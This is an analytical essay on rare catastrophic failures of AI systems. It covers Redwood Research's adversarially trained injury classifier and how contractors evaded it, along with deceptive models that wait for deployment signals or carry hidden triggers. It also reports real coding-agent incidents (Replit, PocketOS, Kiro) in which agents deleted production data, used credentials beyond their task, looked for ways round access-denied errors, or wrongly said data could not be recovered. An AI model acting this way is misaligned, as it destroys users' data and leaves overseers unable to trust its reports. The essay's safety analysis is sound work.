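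The stories came from an archive of fan fiction. Contractors labelled 166,210 snippets for the first training set, each a prompt and a continuation. About 10% contained injuries, because the team had picked prompts that made injuries likely. During training, the team treated doubtful snippets as injuries to make the classifier cautious.

The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new version after each. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it described an injury and the score was below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets. The team discarded the paraphrases that the classifier already caught, and people labelled the rest. This added 12,514 examples, but only 21% of them still described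 an injury.

The third round gave contractors better tools. The page highlighted the words that most affected the score, and when a contractor clicked on a word, the page listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. Contractors looked for replacements that fooled the classifier but kept the injury. This round added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious. For a fair comparison, the team removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one added, so all four classifiers learned from the same number of examples.

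Much of the system's reliability came from a very strict threshold. Ziegler and colleagues set it between 0.0017 and 0.0021, far below 0.5, which would be a natural choice for a classifier. The system therefore rejected anything to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including roughly a quarter of harmless snippets. It rejected 50–60% of the continuations that the generator proposed. The quality of the stories hardly suffered. Raters preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

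A story can continue in many equally good ways, so a filter can reject half of them without making the story much worse. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan pointed out that Go leaves a player far less freedom. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that developers could not be so cautious on such tasks without significantly reducing performance. Controlling a power grid would present the same difficulty, since doing nothing can also cause a blackout and the controller may have only one or two good options.

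### Rare by chance, cheap to find on purpose

The team collected 100,033 new snippets, without selecting for injuries, to measure how often the classifiers failed on ordinary stories. About 2.4% of the snippets (2,447) contained an injury, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of those.

These counts don't quite give the failure rate of the whole system. Ziegler explained to Filan that a violent prompt may lead the generator to propose 20 injurious continuations in a row, any of which the classifier could let through, so such prompts need more weight. The team estimated the whole system's failure rate at about 0.003% with the first classifier and 0.002% after adversarial training, a difference within the margin of error. A count of two in 100,033 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0002% to 0.007%.

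Even a 0.002% failure rate means 2,000 failures over 100 million outputs. Random testing also becomes impractical well before failure rates are as low as a high-stakes use would need. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion outputs, testers would have to check about three billion outputs without finding a failure.

An attacker finds failures much faster. With the tools, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find one in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tools, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, but one person with the tools could still find a failure in about half an hour.

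At a failure rate of 0.002%, someone who samples at random has to check about 50,000 outputs to expect one failure, which would cost $10,000 at 20 cents per check. Twenty-six minutes of deliberate attack by a contractor paid $18 an hour would cost about $8. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that a system will hold up when someone is trying to make it fail.

At first the remaining failures also looked milder. In the worst sampled failure of the first classifier, a character loses his only hand. In the worst from the last classifier, a dead woman meets her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he had died too. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had made the failures somewhat less egregious, but they based this on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

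### The second assessment

A few months later, the Redwood Research team wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they "fell well short" of their target and that their original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor removed the worst failures. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tools and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

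The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious.

Redwood Research offered several explanations. The models were small. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier never trained on the most blatant ones. The team updated the model only once during the tool-assisted round, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. The team also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to flag text more readily only when it matched the style of the attacks, which would help against familiar attackers but not new ones.

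Redwood's researchers did not claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work, because their own choices might explain the poor results. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a first attempt with many mistakes will not produce a system that never fails. It is weak evidence about what a better attempt with larger models would achieve, and its 2022 models are now far out of date.

### The catastrophe Redwood had in mind

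Redwood was mainly worried about a deceptive system, one that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a different goal. The experiment may still seem to support the view that one wrong action is enough for a catastrophe, because its purpose was to prevent a single failure. The failures it found were also incoherent, since a classifier that overlooks a severed hand is not pursuing a goal.

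Ziegler told Filan that the team's two measurements loosely match two strategies open to such a system. It could wait for a clear sign that developers had deployed it, and the team used attacks with unusual inputs to look for behaviour that appears only after such a sign. Or, if it could not tell training from deployment, it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably miss it. The team measured the random failure rate to look for that.

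The second strategy works because deployment is much larger than testing. If the system misbehaves once in 10 million outputs, a test of 100,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of catching it. Over 100 million outputs in deployment, the system has a more than 99.99% chance of misbehaving at least once.

Ziegler and colleagues also imagine a model that misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns its input into a number that begins with 80 zero bits. Testers would never find such an input by brute force, though someone who inspected the model's weights might notice the rule. They suggest that the trigger could still turn up in a large deployment, but 80 bits seems far too many for that to happen by chance. At a billion random inputs a day, the trigger would take about three trillion years to appear on average. With 40 bits it would take about three years, and a test of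 100,000 random inputs would still almost certainly miss it.

In the logs, a deliberate failure of this kind could look exactly like a glitch. The system's next actions distinguish the two. In the interview, Ziegler said that the catastrophes his team feared require a "very specific, coherent set of actions" that a system is very unlikely to stumble into. He also said that a really intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions if it wanted to. He thus agrees with one side of the dispute that a few actions may be enough, and with the other in expecting a goal to be behind them.

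For this reason, Redwood Research came to see the injury task as badly chosen. The classifier could fail by accident whenever it did not understand a scene, and a larger model might do better without anyone learning much about alignment. The team wanted future tasks in which a system could cause a catastrophe only by being competent, such as by breaking into its own data centre and feeding the operators false readings. They found this encouraging because a system with the right incentives can simply not do such a thing, which is easier than avoiding misunderstandings.

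Ziegler expected that failures caused by a system being "too dumb" would become less common as AI improves. That is plausible for the rate per action, but the number of actions is growing. If better models fail a tenth as often and people use them a hundred times as much, total failures rise tenfold. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has improved much more slowly than capability is another reason for doubt. Redwood saw such failures as a flaw in the task, but they also make the experiment useful to those who think a single incoherent failure can be catastrophic. A filter that checked an AI agent's commands to a chemical plant's valves could fail the same way the injury classifier did, by not understanding what an unusual command would do.

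### When the safeguard is the part that fails

An accidental failure could also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, if it occurs in a system that developers use to make other AI systems safe. A *reward model*, for example, is trained to predict how people would rate an answer, and then scores a very large number of answers while another model trains. Other systems test a finished model for hidden aims or monitor its behavior in use. An error in any of these systems might leave another model's misalignment undetected or uncorrected.

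When the reward model gives a bad answer a high score during training, the main model becomes more likely to produce similar answers, which earn more reward. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, because the training process searches for whatever scores well, much as Redwood's contractors searched for injuries that scored low.

One wrongly scored answer barely changes a large model, so the danger in training comes from a flaw that the model can exploit repeatedly. But a helper that approves models for release could put a misaligned system into use with one wrong approval. In either case, a takeover would still require the main system to pursue a goal, so the sceptics' argument about takeover holds. But their advice to leave glitches to product engineers looks much less safe when the glitch is in a helper.

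One commenter replied that frequent human feedback corrects such errors. When the main model begins to exploit a flaw, people rate some of the resulting bad answers, and the reward model learns from those ratings to stop rewarding them. The reward model only has to be right on average about the answers the main model gives at the time, not about every possible answer. In the commenter's view, a fragile reward model mostly makes training more expensive, because people have to rate more answers, rather than more dangerous.

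This works only under the conditions that make Christiano's low-stakes bound reassuring, and the commenter said that low stakes were part of the argument. Those conditions are reasonable for a chatbot whose answers stay on the developer's own computers during training, but not for an agent that can do irreversible damage while it trains, or for the last check before release.

The other side had two further doubts. People might not be able to supply ratings fast enough to teach a model skills that no human has, and mistaken rewards might have lasting effects. If training once rewards a tendency to work against people, later corrections might remove it, or they might teach the model to hide it better. Nobody in the exchange could say which was more likely. If the model learned to hide it, the training would have been high-stakes from the start, because a short run of errors by a reward model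 would have done damage that retraining could not repair.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Redwood could not tell its classifiers apart by random testing, because two misses is practically the same result as three. The problem is worse for commercial systems. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed models handle billions a day. They looked for a way to predict failures from tests that had found none.

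Their method depends on near misses. They estimate the probability that a question will produce the bad behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*, instead of asking the question once and recording whether the model behaved well. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time in a short test and still comply once in 10,000 attempts.

They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Borrowing from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, they assume that for large n

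−log p(n) = C · n^(−β),

and they estimate C and β from the ten highest values in the test. In an invented example, p(100) is 10⁻⁶ and p(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third while n has grown tenfold, so the method predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. This gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest question in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had run only the first thousand questions would have seen nothing worse than 1 in 10,000.

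Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models of the time, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler statistical method underestimated it 72% of the time.

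The forecasts assume that deployment questions come from the same source as the test questions. The experiments did not include attackers who, like Redwood's contractors, adapt their approach to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that forecasts can also be wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training models so that their most severe failures follow a more regular pattern, and reports much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of safety or performance. This may help with accidents, but a deceptive system that waits for a particular signal is a harder case, because it may produce no near misses to extrapolate from until the signal appears.

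*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tries to measure rare failures directly with fewer samples, using a technique called importance sampling. The method alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collects harmful outputs from that version, and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would then yield about 100 harmful answers and an estimated harm rate of one in a million for the original. Measuring that rate by sampling the original would take millions of samples. The estimate can miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

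*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. The researchers run a batch of prompts, keep the fraction with the most extreme results, and generate new prompts near those. They repeat this until some results reach the target severity, then multiply the fractions together. If they keep a tenth at each of four stages and a fifth of the final batch reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.2, or 0.002%. Redwood's filter had the same failure rate, which took 100,033 labelled snippets to measure. Eshra and colleagues report that their method can work with as few as 200 evaluations.

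Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten openly available models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe cases in every one, though the behaviours were modest. The models wasted computing power by writing far too much or, in the case of the open models, by repeating themselves endlessly. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, such as the length of an answer, and many dangerous actions have no obvious halfway point. The researchers warn that their probabilities apply to prompts built by a mathematical procedure and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

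OpenAI has worked on that last question. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) describes removing identifying details from earlier conversations with users and having a new model write the next reply. The resulting estimates of misbehaviour were informative about what happened after release. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as models do in ordinary use, so the method may give a deceptive system fewer clues that it is still being tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted the trend in errors correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the company has started to use the method alongside its other pre-release checks.

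A correct trend does not rule out a single failure, and this method becomes imprecise when failures are very rare. If a developer replays a million conversations and finds no failure of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million. At a billion replies a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. Old conversations also reveal little about what a model will do once a company gives it new tools and permissions.

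## Coding agents that deleted live data

Companies have already given such tools and permissions to coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. These agents can delete files, databases or rented servers without a person typing the command. Several have destroyed live data since July 2025, and these incidents are a practical test of how much harm one wrong action can do.

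### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, tried out Replit, a service whose agent builds programs from plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a "code and action freeze", under which nothing was supposed to change in the production system, the live one that real customers and data depend on. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of his trial.

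The agent could delete the data because Replit let it reach the production database while it was working on development. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and, as SFist (2025) reported, announced that the company would separate the development and production databases.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered his data, as the software writer Jack Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The harm was at the lowest level of the severity scale, but it could easily have been worse if he had believed the agent.

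The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data, and some coverage described a cover-up, which would suggest an aim that continued after the deletion. The fabrication looks more like a recurring fault than a response to the deletion, because Lemkin had complained about made-up data before day nine. The agent also told him that his data was gone for good, which would have done little to hide the deletion.

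### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 involves PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April. The company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing.

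The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

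Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware, he announced that Railway had recovered the data.

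Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed the main facts but disputed Crane's claim that every Railway token gave full access. He wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that the easiest way to create one on the website produced the broadest kind. He added that Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and the recovered data may have come from there.

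The harm slightly exceeded the first level of the scale because it disrupted PocketOS's customers as well as PocketOS, but it came nowhere near affecting a whole region or sector. A person could do the same damage by mistake. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user reported deleting the wrong volume, which held production data, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion request was immediate and permanent.

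### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The cause of the third case is much harder to establish because Amazon disputes it. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

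Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and called the event extremely limited. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon said the claim that this one affected AWS was entirely false.

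The two accounts of the December event are compatible. Misconfigured access explains why a person or an agent could delete the environment, and the agent's choice, if the four sources are right, explains why it happened that day. Amazon is correct that a person with the same access could have done it by hand, but that doesn't show a person would have. The company's internal review of the outage is not public. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said Kiro requests authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise. So either an engineer approved the step or somebody had chosen a setting that let Kiro proceed without approval. On Amazon's description, the harm barely reaches the first level of the scale.

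### Glitches and false beliefs

None of these agents appears to have been trying to destroy anything, but the failures may still have been coherent. The PocketOS agent met an obstacle while pursuing its goal of repairing the staging system, so it looked for a credential and used it. If it believed the volume belonged to staging, its steps were reasonable for the task, apart from using a token nobody had given it for that purpose, and only the belief was wrong. Kiro's reported choice could be similar, since rebuilding an environment from scratch is a normal repair in cloud computing. The Replit deletion is the most likely of the three to be a plain glitch, though the agent may instead have run a routine command it assumed was safe.

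The PocketOS case bears on the sceptics' claim that errors fit together only by luck. The harm required both a decision to delete and a token with enough permissions, and the agent looked for the token because it had decided to delete. An ordinary task can therefore lead an agent through several connected steps to a result nobody wants. The sceptics can fairly answer that the agent takes only steps that help with the task, and that few ordinary tasks require escaping notice or overcoming people who resist.

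Railway's record of the request can show which command arrived, when, and with which token, but not what the agent thought the volume was. An agent with a false belief about staging, one that never considered what the volume was, and one bent on sabotage could all have sent the same request. The surrounding steps are more informative. Crane doesn't describe the agent deleting anything else afterwards or concealing what it had done, which counts against a hidden aim.

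Crane relied heavily on what he called a written confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible answer based on the text in its context, which here included the rules and a question from the person whose data it had deleted. The answer might be correct, but it is not a record of what led to the deletion. The Replit agent, which said it had "panicked", was wrong even about whether a rollback would work.

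Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests of a new model family, describes a monitor that reads this reasoning and grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In one case it summarises, a user at OpenAI had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

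OpenAI reserves level 4 for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and it had never seen Sol take one. Sol did take level 3 actions, which include deleting cloud data without approval, and it took them more often than the previous model, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. This supports the view that serious destructive actions can happen without a plan. However, the finding depends on the monitor's accuracy, and a model could have a plan that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

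### How often agents destroy data in tests

OpenAI has published most of the available measurements. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a harmless-sounding instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that permanently erases files. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. So it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

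The company then measured how well models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions. OwnYourAI reproduces the scores, which range from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, a 2025 model, to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, out of a possible 1.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the model has to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the simulated user's work intact.

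| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work during clean-up | Undoes exactly its own changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on both measures of the second. Training it to respect edits in one kind of situation apparently helped little in another, so a good score on one destructive-action test is weak evidence that a model will do well on a different one.

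Scores on the first test have not improved steadily either. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and Sol 0.83, while the two smaller models scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had previously relied on extra instructions telling its models to be cautious, but with GPT-5.6 it tried to train them to be cautious instead. An agent can avoid destroying anything by doing nothing, so the company also reports how often a model finishes a difficult task correctly without overwriting data. GPT-5.5 and Sol each did this only 44% of the time.

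By September 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project-management and sales software. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When the models also received a policy telling them when to stop and ask the user, the rate was 0.0% for all four models tested. The policy did not reduce service disruption. Sol's rate went from 0.8% to 1.0% and Astra's from 0.0% to 0.3%, though these differences may be noise.

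As with Redwood's filter, a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. OpenAI also designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so Sol's 2.9% rate isn't an estimate of how often it destroys something in ordinary jobs. All the tests were of OpenAI's own models, whereas the PocketOS agent ran on a model from Anthropic.

### Making a wrong action cheaper

A company that can't make its agent reliable can still make the agent's mistakes less expensive. Suppose an agent wipes the production database once in 10,000 tasks and does 50 tasks a day, so it happens about every 200 days. If the newest usable backup is three months old, each accident costs about 90 days of records. With a nightly backup stored where the agent can't reach it, each accident costs one day of records at most. The agent is exactly as unreliable as before, and the loss is 90 times smaller. (In Christiano's notation, the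 company has lowered ρ and left the error rate alone.)

Restoring from a backup works only if the backup survives the action that destroys the original. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data, so deleting the volume removed the company's access to both.

A delay before deletion works similarly. Before the incident, Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours if someone deleted it through the website, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab wrote that the 48-hour delay now applies to both. It would have reduced the PocketOS disaster to an outage, because Crane noticed within minutes. The delay offers much less protection against damage that goes unnoticed. If an agent fills a database with invented records, as Replit's agent reportedly did, and nobody checks for a month, the delay has long expired and the recent backups contain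 the invented records too.

Narrow permissions remove the dangerous option. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the request, whatever the agent believed about staging. OpenAI's Codex agents run by default in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, where they have no network access and cannot edit files outside the current project. An agent under those limits might still have found the token, but could not have used it to contact Railway. Users can loosen the limits and often have good reason to, since an agent without network access can't install missing software.

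A confirmation step turns the agent's output into a request that someone else has to approve. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistaken deletions, the average damage from a mistaken request falls by 90%. But reviewers get tired, and they probably won't read an approval prompt carefully if it appears a hundred times a day.

Agents also look for ways around obstacles. In one test in the Astra card, OpenAI started models just after they had met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to find another way to do the task 64% of the time and Astra 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI had switched off the system-level safeguards that might have stopped the attempts. Still, the PocketOS agent did much the same thing when it looked for a token. A company that relies on access restrictions should check that other files don't contain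 credentials that would let an agent bypass them.

A written instruction is the weakest of these measures. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the PocketOS agent had a rule against destructive commands that a user hadn't requested. Both relied on the model to comply, so they failed when the model did. Crane concluded that the systems that carry out the request must enforce such rules.

The three incidents partly support each side of the dispute. A single request shut down a company's normal operations for a weekend, with no attacker and no plan to cause harm. But Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, Amazon's service returned after 13 hours, and none of the cases came close to the second level of harm. These three may not be typical. Prisma, which sells database tools, mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables and another that deleted a database along with its snapshots, and nobody has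 a full count of such incidents. Companies that suffer a permanent loss may also prefer not to publicise it.

These incidents only partly support the sceptics' further premise that ordinary safety engineering keeps single mistakes small. Replit separated its databases, Railway extended its delay and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. These measures were sensible, but the companies adopted them after the damage. Learning from accidents works if the first one is survivable. Accidents involving data usually are, because data is easy to copy and a good copy is as useful as the original, but a backup can't reverse physical harm such as the poisoning of a town.

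The harm in the PocketOS case was limited to that company and its customers partly because the token the agent found belonged to PocketOS. The token gave access to everything PocketOS kept at Railway, but not to other Railway customers' data. If an agent with the same false belief had found one of Railway's own administrator credentials, it might have deleted other companies' data too in the same nine seconds.

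## Faults that spread through infrastructure: the CrowdStrike update and the 2003 blackout

Two failures that involved no AI agent show how an error without a goal can spread far beyond one company. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent the same faulty file to millions of computers. In August 2003 a handful of failures in Ohio grew within an afternoon into a blackout across eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The faults spread in different ways, and each requires a different defence.

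### One file, more than 8 million computers

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program that fails usually closes and leaves everything else running, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer. The fault came from detection rules that CrowdStrike's engineers write and send out as data files, not from the machine-learning models that Falcon also contains.

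CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike added this rule type to Falcon in February 2024. The early rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required Falcon to check that field. Falcon read past the end of the 20-value list into other memory and crashed Windows.

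Several checks could have caught this. The Content Validator examined the new rule, but on the assumption that 21 values would be there. The 12 fixed cases in the automated tests all accepted anything in the last field. Falcon had no safeguard against reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did neither with rule files. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company trusted the new rule partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked.

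CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* puts the number of crashed devices at more than 8 million, and The Stack at over 8.5 million. Macs, Linux machines and Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. Urgent Communications' *CrowdStrike blames crash on buggy security-content update* lists travellers, hospital patients and businesses among those affected. CrowdStrike's preliminary review did not estimate the cost of the disruption, but if the crashed machines were out of use for an average of one day, users lost about 8 million machine-days.

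Repair took much longer than 78 minutes because a computer has to stay running to download a corrected file, and many of these crashed every time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround for machines that could not stay online. Although the faulty file had spread quickly over the internet, repair depended on how fast technicians could work. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows copies of Falcon were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so they somewhat overstate how quickly the crashed ones recovered.

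This was a common-mode failure. Each computer crashed on its own for the same reason, not because another computer had crashed. A hospital with a spare computer for every desk would therefore have gained nothing if the spares were online and also ran Falcon on Windows.

### From a silent alarm to a blackout

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, in the area run by the utility FirstEnergy. At 13:31, on an ordinary warm afternoon, a generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie shut down, so FirstEnergy had to bring in more power over its transmission lines. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in its control room stalled while processing an alarm. The rest of the control system still collected data, but operators no longer received alerts when equipment failed. The main computer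 that ran the alarms stopped at 14:41, and its backup stopped at 14:54. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the computers were failing and were working on them, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped working.

At 15:05 a 345,000-volt line touched a tree and switched off. Power lines stretch and sag as they heat up, and FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath its lines grow too tall. When a line switches off, its share of the electricity moves immediately to the remaining lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it. Two more of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines soon touched trees and switched off. People at neighbouring organisations called to report problems, but the operators discounted the reports because they conflicted with their out-of-date picture of the grid.

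From 15:39 the lower-voltage lines began to fail too. By about 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Even that may have been too late, and nobody did it. At 16:06 an overloaded line that brought power into northern Ohio from the east shut down, and its load moved onto lines in neighbouring areas. Automatic switches disconnected lines and generators one after another to prevent damage. Within about six minutes, parts of the north-eastern grid had broken into separate electrical islands.

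Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this was a cascade, which spread along physical connections instead of striking identical copies.

About 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion in total, and reports that Ontario's manufacturing shipments fell by 2.3 billion Canadian dollars. A blackout can also kill people, such as those who rely on medical equipment at home. *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004), an official notice, calls the 2003 blackout the largest in North American history. It clearly reached the second level of the severity scale, harm to a region.

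### The rule that any one part may fail

Grid equipment breaks without warning, so operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires them to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of whichever single generator or line matters most at that moment. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to readjust the grid so that it could survive the next one.

Suppose three equal lines carry a total of 900 megawatts, and each can carry 500 in an emergency. If one fails, the other two carry 450 each and the grid survives. If a second fails before the operators adjust anything, the last line has to carry all 900, so it fails too. But if the operators use their 30 minutes to reduce the total flow to 500, by starting generators closer to the customers or cutting off some demand, the last line can carry the full flow when the second fails.

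The rule works very well when failures are independent. If each of the three lines fails at random once a year, there are about three failures a year. After each one, the chance that either of the other two lines fails within 30 minutes is about 1 in 8,760. Two failures would therefore come too close together only about once in 2,900 years.

FirstEnergy met the rule until 15:05. After the first line touched a tree, the company had 30 minutes to make the grid safe again, but its operators didn't know they had lost a line. The 30-minute limit protects the grid only if someone notices the loss. The failures were also related, because one company had neglected the trees under all the lines and each loss pushed more current through those that were left. The Task Force says that several failures in one area are likely to be "interdependent rather than random", and that planners should anticipate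 them. In a few places operators do prepare for two losses at once, such as where two lines share towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

Staff at MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, were also responsible for noticing problems. Their software estimated the state of the grid and tested what would happen if another part failed. Bad data disrupted it at 12:15. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. A colleague discovered this at about 14:40, but the software failed again because it had not been updated to show that a line elsewhere in Ohio had gone down. It was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

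The early failures in the 2003 blackout were small, and preventing one of them might have changed the outcome. When investigators simulated the afternoon with the Lake Erie generating unit still running, they found no overloads above emergency limits, even with the first line out of service.

### How many failures were there?

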